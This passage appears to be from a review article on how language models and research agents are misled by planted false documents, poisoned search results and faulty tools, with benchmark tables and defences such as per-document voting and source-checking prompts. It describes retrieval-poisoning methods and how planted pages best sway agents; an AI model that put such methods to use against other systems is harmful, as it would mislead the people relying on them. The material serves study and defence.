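| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
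| VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models recovered from planted errors more than twice as often as ordinary models on three benchmarks, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. Ordinary models were also more accurate overall on LogiQA2 (58.4% versus 54.1%). Nyandwi and colleagues think LogiQA2 questions reward quick recognition of an argument's form.

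Their "recovery" covers more than correcting errors, because the list of failures includes skipped steps and lucky guesses, and a lucky guess is already correct. Ordinary models took more shortcuts on LogiQA2 (34% of answers, against 20%), so some of their apparent recoveries may be harmless shortcuts.

The study also found that text-only models were about 14 points less accurate when their reasoning expressed uncertainty, probably in part because hard questions provoke more of it. Revising a step was a better sign than expressing doubt, since among answers with a detected failure, those containing a self-correction were right 39 points more often than those without one.

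### Why errors from outside are a different test

These experiments show that reasoning models can often repair a false step when they could have solved the problem anyway and still have the information they need to do so. They may not be able to repair an outside error this way. Addition is enough to show that 3 + 4 = 6 is false, but to find out that the $45 textbook price is out of date, the buyer has to check another source, which none of these tests required. The buyer also has better reason to trust a shop's page than a stray line of bad arithmetic.

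Most of von Recum and colleagues' errors interrupted a chain of reasoning that was already on course, but a false document can also shape the reasoning from the start. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put short notes, some of them misleading, before science and language questions. One note defined a paradox as an exaggeration. They tested two models that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. After one of the misleading notes, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 96% to 77% with reasoning on and from 86% to 74% with reasoning off. Reasoning still helped, but its advantage shrank from 10 points to 3. For Hunyuan-7B, two misleading notes removed the advantage. Qwen3-8B could answer nearly all the questions without a note, so in most of its losses false information displaced an answer it could already give.

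The contrast with the near-complete recovery that von Recum and colleagues reported is suggestive, but the studies used different models, questions and errors. None of them made a direct comparison, which would plant the same false sentence in the same task, once as the model's own reasoning step and once as tool output, with the same counterevidence available each time.

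## Experiments that give a model false documents

In the simplest tests of how a model handles outside errors, the researcher chooses the documents it sees and asks for an answer straight away. The model cannot search for more evidence, so its skill at searching doesn't affect the result.

Interest in false documents came largely from computer security. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defences, and one of the papers it started from was PoisonedRAG, a 2024 study of deliberate attacks. Security researchers want to know the worst that a determined attacker can do, whereas a school with old files needs to know the effects of ordinary mistakes.

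### One article and four ways to damage it

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested ordinary mistakes. They wrote a short reference article, stating the answer outright, for each of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of error at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious).

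An invented question in the same format is "How many chromosomes does a normal human body cell have?", with the options A) 23, B) 44, C) 46 and D) 48.

| Version | Answer in the article |
|---|---|
| Clean | C) 46 |
| Factual corruption | D) 48 |
| Contradiction | C) 46, then a sentence asserting that D) 48 is correct |
| Number typo | C) 64 |
| Off-topic filler | C) 46, then two or three sentences about microscopes |

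Every version follows the same template, which ends by attributing the information to authoritative references.

The researchers put 700 of the questions to five models. For each question, the software searched the collection and added the five closest articles to the model's input. A filter restricted each search to one type of article, such as moderate contradictions, so that the content changed while the search system stayed the same. Each type includes only one article per question, so the other four articles would normally be about something else, and nothing in the input could correct a false one. The prompt did not warn the model that the articles might be wrong.

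Three more conditions served as controls: no documents, clean articles only, and an unfiltered search over all the versions together. The rows for damaged articles below show averages over the three levels of severity.

| Percentage correct | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
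| Off-topic filler | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Number typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Clean articles raised every model's score to at least 98.6%, so the five would have looked practically equal in a test that used only clean articles. With factually corrupted articles, their scores ranged from 27% to 75%. Qwen scored 4.5 points higher than Opus without documents but 45 points lower with false ones.

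It helps to compare these scores with what was possible. A model that cannot check anything has no way to spot a false answer to a question it knows nothing about. The best it can do is use the article when it doesn't know the answer and keep its own answer when it does. With Opus's knowledge, such a reader would score 100% on clean articles and about 79% on false ones. Opus came close to both, with 99.7% and 74.7%. Qwen could have scored about 83% on false articles and scored 30%. Of the questions it answered correctly without documents, at least

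(83.1 − 29.9) / 83.1 ≈ 64%

went wrong when the article was false. The same calculation gives 5% for Opus. These figures are close relatives of the override rate, although a wrong answer is not always the planted one.

MMLU's questions are probably in the training data of all five models, which may explain some of Opus's success. A model cannot rely on memorized answers when the false document is a school's own purchasing policy.

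### Why some errors looked harmless

Filler had little effect mostly because of the experiment's design. Yang, Ma and Du describe the filler in one place as replacing an article's content and in another as text added after it. The scores fit the second description. Llama scored 94% with filler and 42% with no documents, so the answer must still have been in the article.

Typos appeared to do little harm for a similar reason. The article with "C) 64" still has the right letter, and the scorer checks only the letter. In an open question, a model that copied the number would be wrong. These results therefore give little reassurance about the textbook buyer, where the outcome depends on a single figure.

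Contradictions lowered scores much more, even though the article also contained the right answer. Qwen scored 42%, about half its score without documents. The false sentence came after the true one, which may have made Qwen more likely to give the false answer, since Garcia found that small models often follow the last line of a worked solution. Testing this would require articles with the two sentences in the opposite order.

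For factual corruption, the severity of the error, from subtle to obvious, made almost no difference. For contradictions, four of the five models did worst at the moderate level. Sonnet, for example, scored 41% there and 56% at each of the other two levels. No person checked the severity labels, so the dip may only reflect what Claude 3 Haiku wrote when asked for a moderate contradiction. Haiku wrote every error, and two of the tested models belong to the same family, so repeating the test with errors written by a second model would be a useful check.

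The scoring also makes the small differences less certain. The researchers accessed the models through different interfaces and took the first letter from A to D in each reply as the answer, which could misread a reply that begins with other words. This might explain the 4.5-point gap between Qwen and Opus without documents, but it is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

### Why a mixed collection hides the worst case

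In the unfiltered search, about 79% of the retrieved articles were damaged, yet Opus still scored 95% and DeepSeek R1 scored 91%. These scores may overstate the models' resistance to error, because a model could often get the right answer by choosing the one that most articles supported. Each question has 13 articles. Seven of them (the clean one, three with filler and three with typos) support only the right answer, three contradict themselves, and three support only the wrong answer. The search did not pick evenly among these versions, so the exact mix in each input is unknown.

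The factual-corruption test gives the model only one relevant source, which is false. The models rank differently on this task than on the mixed collection. Sonnet and Qwen both scored about 82% on the mixed collection but were 22 points apart on factual corruption. R1 beat Sonnet by nine points on the mixed collection but scored slightly lower than Sonnet on factual corruption.

Averages hide even more when errors are rare. Suppose one question in a hundred comes with only a false article and the rest come with clean ones. At the scores above, Qwen would average 99.3% and Opus 99.5%. The two averages are close even though Qwen fails on 70% of the bad cases and Opus on 25%, so a tester who cares about the bad cases has to report them separately.

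### Real web pages about health

The articles in *RAGStress* are artificial, since no real encyclopedia gives the answer to an exam question by letter. An earlier study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025), found similar falls in accuracy with real web pages. It used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. For each question, human assessors had already marked some web pages as helpful and others as harmful because they contradicted the medical consensus. The study also used false pages written by a language model, including some written from scratch to support the wrong answer.

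Six models each read one page and answered in their own words, and another model judged which side each answer took. The table shows the results for two of the six models on neutrally worded questions.

| Percentage correct | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 89 | 82 | 86 | 86 |
| Helpful page | 98 | 99 | 95 | 95 |
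| Harmful page | 38 | 43 | 70 | 80 |
| False page written from scratch by a model | 4 | 3 | 19 | 31 |

There were only 27 general health questions, so the scores without a page are rough. GPT-5's 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 96%. But the small sample can't explain such large drops in accuracy. With a single false page written by a model, GPT-5 was right about 3% of the time on general health questions, although it could answer most of them without a page.

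Models resisted false pages about COVID-19 much better, even though GPT-5 knew only slightly more about that topic. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against misinformation on such a prominent topic. Differences between the pages might also explain the gap, because the COVID-19 pages came from a collection of news articles and the others from the wider web. But the gap remained when the researchers used the same methods to generate false pages for both topics, which makes the training explanation more plausible.

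The user's wording also affected the answers. When GPT-4.1 read harmful pages on general health, it was right 51% of the time if the question leaned towards the truth and 33% if it leaned towards a falsehood, for example by attributing a false claim to the user's doctor. Helpful documents in the same input could preserve accuracy, as in the mixed collection of *RAGStress*.

### What makes a false source persuasive

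The pages that a model wrote from scratch misled the health models more than the harmful pages that people had written. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, looked at what gives a source this kind of influence. Their tests put a conversation among colleagues into the model's input and asked for one estimate. In one scenario, an analyst reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers, while a senior colleague, a bank and a customer put the figure at 45% to 48%. The researchers changed only how the analyst presented the 75%:

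- The bare version gave the figure alone.
- A fuller version described a plausible method, with 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts.
- Another added a believable margin of error, from 72% to 78%.
- The impossible version had the same method but a margin from 74.97% to 75.03%.
- The jargon version described a technical procedure that did not suit the task.

A simple calculation shows that the reported margin is impossible. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, which is more than 50 times as wide as the reported one.

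To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

which is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In the example, the others average 46%, so an estimate of 60.5% gives an influence of 0.5.

When the other three all disagreed with the analyst, a plausible method with believable statistics raised influence by an average of 0.45 over the bare claim. Unsuitable jargon had very little effect. Disclosing a conflict of interest shifted influence by only 0.02 overall, and signs of seniority had no measurable effect. Those last two cues were rather faint, though. One disclosure was the remark "Same model I built when I sourced them," and a plainer statement might have had more effect.

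Impossible statistics worked nearly as well as valid ones. Across six models and three scenarios, they added about 74% as much influence as valid statistics did, compared with describing the method alone. Yet when the researchers showed the models the analyst's claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. (They were much worse at a subtler flaw in an advertising scenario, and they criticised every valid claim too.)

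Models sometimes noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. In the customer scenario, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible margin in 12% to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such margin suspicious but decided to give the analyst's work "significant weight".

Pradhan and Goley ran four models with and without step-by-step reasoning. In both modes, impossible statistics were about as persuasive as valid ones. In three of the four models, reasoning increased the advantage of a well-presented claim over a bare one.

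The researchers also trained a classifier on the internal activity of two open models to separate valid from impossible statistics. It usually succeeded when a claim appeared alone, but did little better than chance when the claim was one of four sources. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong internal signal of errors in models' own reasoning. The models in the four-source test may not be checking the numbers.

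A specific instruction can help. The researchers gave the models a checklist that told them to compare precision with sample size, look for implausibly high correlations and check whether the method suited the study.

| Influence of the analyst | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
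| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The checklist seems to have made the models more selective, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced blanket scepticism. The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model, and GPT-5.4 lost much of its trust in the impossible version but hardly any in the valid one. However, the checklist named the kinds of flaw that the researchers had planted, which a real user could not do in advance. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect.

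These tests measure influence rather than accuracy because the conversations have no correct answer. The company might really keep 75% of its customers even if the analyst got the margin of error wrong. An impossible margin is a good reason to trust the analyst less, but it doesn't determine how much less.

### Answering from each document separately

One way to keep a single false page from misleading a model is to have the model read the pages separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once from each document, or from each small group of documents, and software combines the answers. A false page can then corrupt only the answer from its own group.

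For multiple-choice questions, the software can count votes. Suppose a search returns ten pages, one of them corrupt, and the nine sound pages give six votes for A, two for B and one "I don't know". The corrupt page can raise B to three votes at most, so A still wins. The result is safe whenever the winner's lead among the sound pages is larger than the number of corrupt pages.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore picks out the keywords in each answer and drops those that appear in few answers. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again.

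The guarantee rests on the assumption that useful pages outnumber corrupt ones. In the factual-corruption test of *RAGStress*, the only relevant article was false, so no method of counting pages could have helped. Ordinary errors can also break the assumption when pages copy the same wrong price, because those pages are no more independent than voting agents that read the same page.

Isolation requires more model calls. Ten pages take ten calls, which can run at the same time, and an eleventh to combine the answers. Isolation also keeps the model from connecting information on different pages, such as the price of a book on one and the delivery charge on another. Larger groups reduce that problem, but they leave fewer votes, and one bad page can corrupt a whole group's answer.

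On a set of questions about recent news, Xiang and colleagues report 71% accuracy with clean documents, compared with 69% for a model that read all the passages together. When a passage was corrupt, they could guarantee a correct answer for only 38% of the questions, though the model may well answer others correctly. In tests, actual attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all far weaker than current ones.

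*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra model calls by combining the documents before the model reads them. It represents each small combination of documents as a point in space, so that combinations with similar meanings lie close together. It then finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the points, takes the combination at the cluster's centre and blends those documents into one input. With a fifth of the retrieved texts corrupted, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, and the attacks succeeded 1% of the time.

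This method also needs a sound majority, but of document combinations rather than single documents, which is a stricter condition. If two of ten documents are false, 28 of the 45 possible pairs (62%) contain no false document, so the condition holds. With groups of three, only 56 of 120 (47%) contain no false document, so it fails. When the condition holds, the proof limits how far false documents can shift the blended input, but it does not guarantee that the model's answer will be right.

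## Experiments on research agents that search among false pages

A research agent chooses its own searches, reads the results and searches again before it answers, so a single false page should do less damage than it would to a model that can use only the pages it is given. Several recent experiments tested this by adding one or more false pages to the material an agent can search.

### One wrong summary among true records

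*DRNoise*, the benchmark behind the stopping model described earlier, contains 100 tasks. In one, the agent must find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to look up each supplier's code in a vendor directory, check when the certificates expire, and compare the scheduled and actual arrival times of the shipments. A second set of records, which uses payment account numbers instead of vendor codes, leads to the same answer.

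In the clean condition, the agent searches these records and a large collection of background documents. The noisy condition adds one page, a short trade-magazine review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. The agent can still search the records, which refute the review. Each search returns excerpts from five documents, and the agent can take up to 100 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

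| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, false page added | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The override rate here uses a clean search as its baseline rather than the model's memory, because the model can't remember invented suppliers. Qwen3-32B lost few points only because its score started low, and its override rate is based on about 13 tasks per run.

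GPT-5.4's score also dropped in a different research framework, MiroFlow, from 70% in the clean condition to 22% in the noisy one. With a keyword-based search engine, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks in the clean condition, and it gave the planted answer on all 23 in the noisy one.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found a similar collapse in accuracy on an artificial web of 15,476 articles about invented events. With one false article planted at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. In one question, several articles gave the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million, and the planted article gave it as $8.7 million.

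### Finding a refutation and using it

In the experiments, agents sometimes stopped before they found a refutation and sometimes found one but didn't use it. The stopping model separated these two failures.

GPT-5.4 often stopped searching early. In the run that *DRNoise* analyses in detail, adding the false page cut the average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks on which the agent retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. The agent switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks, and it had a complete set in only ten of those. In many of the other 58, it may still have found enough to refute the planted answer, since one late shipment rules out Orison but does not identify Brindle.

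The researchers also read three of the failed runs closely:

- On a question about a code name, the agent searched twice, got the same five documents both times and stopped. Nothing it had retrieved could settle the question.
- Another task asked for a branch whose battery was online. The agent named a branch even though a record in its results listed that branch's battery as under maintenance.
- In a second supplier task, the agent had enough records by its seventh search to identify the right supplier. They included a delivery by the wrong one that was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned that record again, and the agent still chose the late supplier.

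The researchers picked these runs to illustrate different failures, so they don't show how common each one is. In a test without searching, GPT-5.4 was given all the records directly and solved every task. When the false summary was added, it still solved 91 and failed nine, giving the planted answer on eight of them. Even if all nine failures were among the 68 tasks on which it had switched answers, it solved at least 59 of those 68 when given the full records. Gathering the evidence therefore seems to have been the larger problem, although comparing records may also be easier when they arrive together than when they are scattered over several searches.

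Accuracy also suffered because the truth was harder to find than the falsehood. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12% to 63%, and its override rate fell from 84% to 36%.

Early stopping doesn't explain every case. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5 made about as many tool calls with the false article (6.6 on average) as without it (6.5). In some runs it read five or six articles, including true ones, and still reported the $8.7 million fine.

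### False conclusions in long reports

Research agents often write long reports from many sources, which gives a false claim more chances to be diluted or contradicted. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such reports with MisKnow-Agent, a system that invents a specific false conclusion for each of 100 research questions and writes documents that support it.

One question is a request for chemists' advice on simulating a catalyst in an electric field when the catalyst's orientation is unknown. The planted documents claim that a program called Gaussian 23 has a new keyword that solves the problem, that it improves accuracy by at least 17.3%, and that 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it. People checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative sources and confirmed they were false. The researchers used a document only if five models with web search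 also classified it as misleading.

The researchers tested two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. They counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or disputed it. No report endorsed a false conclusion without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one planted document. The 0% baseline is unsurprising, since an agent is unlikely to invent the same keyword and percentages by itself, but it means that the planted documents caused the endorsements. Planting more documents raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

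These percentages include runs in which the agent never retrieved a planted document. In the standard test, which allowed up to three planted documents, the agents retrieved at least one in 72% to 98% of runs, depending on the framework and model. In those runs, the adoption rate ranged from 51% to 81%.

As in *DRNoise*, one document misled most of the systems much of the time, but here the evidence against it was harder to find. In *DRNoise*, a supplier's late shipment directly contradicts the claim that the supplier is punctual, whereas an agent that doubts the Gaussian keyword has to establish that the keyword does not exist. Some of the endorsements are therefore more excusable than the *DRNoise* failures.

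### How the page looks and when the agent finds it

Zhu and colleagues found that a false document's position in the search results hardly mattered. Average adoption was 66.2% when the planted documents were at the top of the list and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so their results don't conflict with this.

Presentation had more influence. Reports endorsed the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the documents looked like academic papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. The papers were also several times longer than the posts, so their extra detail may have helped as much as their format. Attributing a document to a prestigious institution rather than an obscure one raised that rate from 46.2% to 61.0%, but a middling institution was almost as effective, at 57.7%.

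*DRNoise* shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.4's override rate was 84% for the trade review and 83% for an official audit report making the same claim, but 54% for a hedged, anonymous forum post. In both studies, sources that looked weak were less persuasive, but sources more prestigious than an ordinary professional one were not much more persuasive.

Timing made the biggest difference. Zhu and colleagues introduced the false documents at different stages of the research:

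| When the documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches, when relevant | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| After the last search, just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Some agents in the middle condition may never have retrieved a false document, which could explain part of the gap between the middle and bottom rows. It can't explain the gap between the top and bottom rows, because the researchers placed the documents directly in the results in both conditions. A document that arrives early has to compete with everything the agent finds afterwards. WebThinker, which condenses its sources and drafts a report section by section, resisted early documents better than DeerFlow but lost that advantage when the documents arrived at the end. It probably resisted the early documents because later research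 displaced the false claim, not because it recognised the claim as false.

For the textbook buyer, this means a wrong price is most dangerous when it appears in the last search before the order. A tester who always plants the error in the first search could badly underestimate the risk.

### Instructions, extra searches and a second check

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to check its sources. In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to check that the retrieved documents supported the answer and to keep searching for confirmation raised GPT-5.4's noisy accuracy from 12% to 28%. One weakness is that the false review does support the false answer.

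More specific instructions worked much better. Accuracy reached 67% when the prompt warned the agent that summaries might state an answer directly and told it to trust the underlying records over the summaries. Accuracy was 64% when the prompt required at least two record-level sources. But both prompts describe the form of the planted error in advance, as Pradhan and Goley's statistical checklist did.

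Telling a model to check a source can backfire if the instruction is badly worded. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave models a single passage and told them to check its reliability, then either answer from it or decline to answer. On events from before the models' training ended, this instruction raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8%, apparently because it also gave the passage priority over what the model had learned in training. When the passage was true, the instruction lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

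Requiring an agent to search more can reduce the harm done by an unreliable page. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on risks including misinformation, hidden instructions and advertising by placing one unreliable page last in the first set of search results. GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful response in about 74% of tests when it was allowed up to nine searches but could stop earlier, and in 37% when it had to use all nine. Reminding the agent that some websites are unreliable had little effect, but using a separate model to filter the search results roughly halved the harmful responses.

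Zhu and colleagues tried two defences using DeerFlow. The first was a prompt, given before the research began, instructing the agent to treat what it found as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it. The second was another agent that checked each claim in the finished report with its own searches.

| Defence | Reports endorsing the false conclusion (range over three models) |
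|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt before research | 37–57% |
| Check after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences together worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the combination gave 62%, slightly worse than either defence alone (57% and 58%). The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection as the original agent, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation. The approver in the textbook example would have the same problem if it looked up the price on the same shop's page.

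### Is the planted page too well aimed?

The false review in *DRNoise* answers the agent's question almost word for word. Real pages seldom match a question so closely, so the test may exaggerate the danger from false pages.

Well-aimed false pages do exist. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that both chatbots repeated a journalist's made-up blog post as fact. According to Futurism, the post praised the journalist's own hot-dog skills, and the chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. A search consultant quoted in the same article said a company could use the same method by publishing a list of the year's best waterproof shoes with its own brand first. There was probably little else online about the journalist's hot-dog skills, so the case shows that such pages can work but does not show that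 they can outweigh good counterevidence.

Pages that are less well aimed do less harm. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted true information that answered a slightly different question. For example, an agent asked for the official winner of an Oscar might find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points and at most 17.3, and in one combination it rose. These pages were still deliberately close to the question, so an ordinary page the agent found by chance would probably do even less harm.

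Naturally outdated pages also cause far fewer errors. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained, without planting anything. With live web search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 93.5% of simple questions correctly, even though it opened no page in 53.6% of its searches. Not opening pages sometimes led to wrong answers. Asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, it searched once, opened nothing and said yes, five months after his successor had taken over.

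In controlled tests of seven model configurations, Walters and colleagues found outdated answers in 6.4% of cases where a model relied on search excerpts alone, and in 1.3% where it cited a page it had opened. These rates are far lower than the override rates in *DRNoise*. One likely reason is that a current page often stated the right answer as plainly as the old one. GPT-5.4 also benefited when it was given a true report that stated the answer directly. The objection is therefore largely right about the size of the effect. The *DRNoise* figures apply to cases where a false page gives a ready-made answer and the truth must be pieced together.

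### Is it reasonable to trust a direct answer?

A trade magazine is usually a decent source, and trusting one saves an agent several searches. The standard *DRNoise* tasks never include a true summary, so an agent could do well in the noisy condition by ignoring every summary. In ordinary work, an agent that did this would lose a lot of good information.

This defence is strongest when the agent has seen only the false page and checking it would take a lot of work. But on most tasks GPT-5.4 had already shown that it could work out the answer from the records, typically in about seven searches. The defence also fails for the run in which the agent twice retrieved proof of a late delivery, and trusting a hedged, anonymous forum post more than half the time is hard to defend.

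People using the same search tool as Shah and Ozgur's agents scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was only 50 questions, and the participants knew that some articles might be plausible but false. But the agents had a similar warning in their prompt, with instructions to be sceptical and compare sources. The result shows that a careful reader can resist the false article while still using search.

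### How often agents meet such pages

Neither *DRNoise* nor Zhu and colleagues measured how often a research agent encounters a false page in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of 8,933 top search results came from content farms or similar low-quality sites, but a site's quality does not determine whether its claims are true. They warn that their failure rates are not estimates of how often deployed agents fail.

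Misinformation may be much rarer than outdated information. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a test set of 406 questions, of which 55 are labelled as conflicts due to outdated information and only four as conflicts due to misinformation. But agents draw heavily on pages that almost anyone can write. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that sites such as Reddit supplied 17% to 23% of the web addresses that three open research agents retrieved. It is unknown how many of those pages contain false claims.

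The effect of false pages on overall accuracy depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how often agents encounter them. GPT-5.4's 66-point drop would lower its overall accuracy by less than one point if it encountered a page like the false review on one task in a hundred, but by about 13 points if it encountered one on every fifth task.

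## Experiments with tools that return wrong results or fail

A research agent that meets one false page can often find a true one, but a faulty search tool may return the same error every time, leaving the agent only its own knowledge to check it against. Yang and colleagues tested how 14 models handle faulty tools. They altered the output of a web search tool, a second agent that summarises documents, and a code executor, which runs short programs.

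### Three tools with altered results

The search test used 418 factual questions, such as who the chancellor of Germany is. For each question, the researchers chose a false answer in advance, and another model rewrote the search results to support it. The false answer could be plausible (the former chancellor Olaf Scholz), unrelated (the number 11) or invented ("Teslan Fengrave"). The researchers removed any result that still contained the true answer, so an agent could search repeatedly without finding evidence against the false one.

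In the sub-agent test, the agent had to summarise three named papers or novels without seeing the text. It could request a five-sentence summary of each. The altered summaries either replaced the main claim with a false one or added a false claim. In one, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used convolution instead of attention.

The code executor was used for 300 one-step arithmetic problems. Software multiplied or divided every number in its output by a fixed factor, between 1.01 and 2 in the main test, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.2, the textbook total of $2,604 could come back as $2,170 or −$2,170. Running the program again gave the same wrong figure.

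| Average over 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate, plausible error | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate, plausible error | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The models could answer only about half of the search questions unaided, so the override rate measures their judgment better. It exceeded 50% even for facts that never change. Before searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after searching.

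The correct answer to a sum doesn't change over time, and the models got most sums right without a tool. But a real code executor almost never gets a sum wrong, so trusting it over one's own arithmetic is usually sensible. A reversed sign should raise suspicion, and apparently it did. On sums they could do themselves, the models adopted 33.5% of the wrong results on average, but roughly half of those that kept the right sign, so they must have adopted far fewer of those with the sign reversed. They also adopted cruder errors less often, but still accepted unrelated search answers in 12.6% of cases and calculations that were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 in 24.5%.

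A model that resisted one tool's errors did not always resist another's. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 5% of the wrong calculations but 68% of the plausible false search answers. The four GPT models in the main test got 85% to 94% of the calculations right unaided, but adopted the tool's wrong figure on 49% to 60% of the calculations they could do unaided.

Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four stronger models, with 90 questions:

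| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate | 95% interval for the override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% | 23.5–50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% | 13.6–54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% | 25.6–54.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% | 23.8–46.8% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the four. All four have lower override rates than the 56.4% average in the main test, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers. A single right answer without the tool counted as knowledge here, so a few of the "known" answers may have been lucky guesses.

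Guessing matters much more in another test, where the agent used a sub-agent's reading report to answer four-option questions about a long document. When the report contained a false sentence, models abandoned 91.9% of the answers they had got right without the report. But they averaged only 40% correct without it, and blind guessing would give 25%, so many of those right answers were probably weak guesses that a sensible reader would drop. The 91.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about the models' judgment, though it does show how vulnerable a system is when only one agent reads the source.

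In a comparison of six models, adoption of wrong calculations fell from 40% when a tool returned them to 2% when the same output appeared in the user's message. Adoption of wrong search results did not fall in this way. The tool version of the calculation prompt told the models to use the executor, and without that instruction they probably did the sums themselves. A tester who pastes a wrong calculation into the prompt could therefore miss most cases where a model would accept it from a tool.

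### Noticing the error and passing it on

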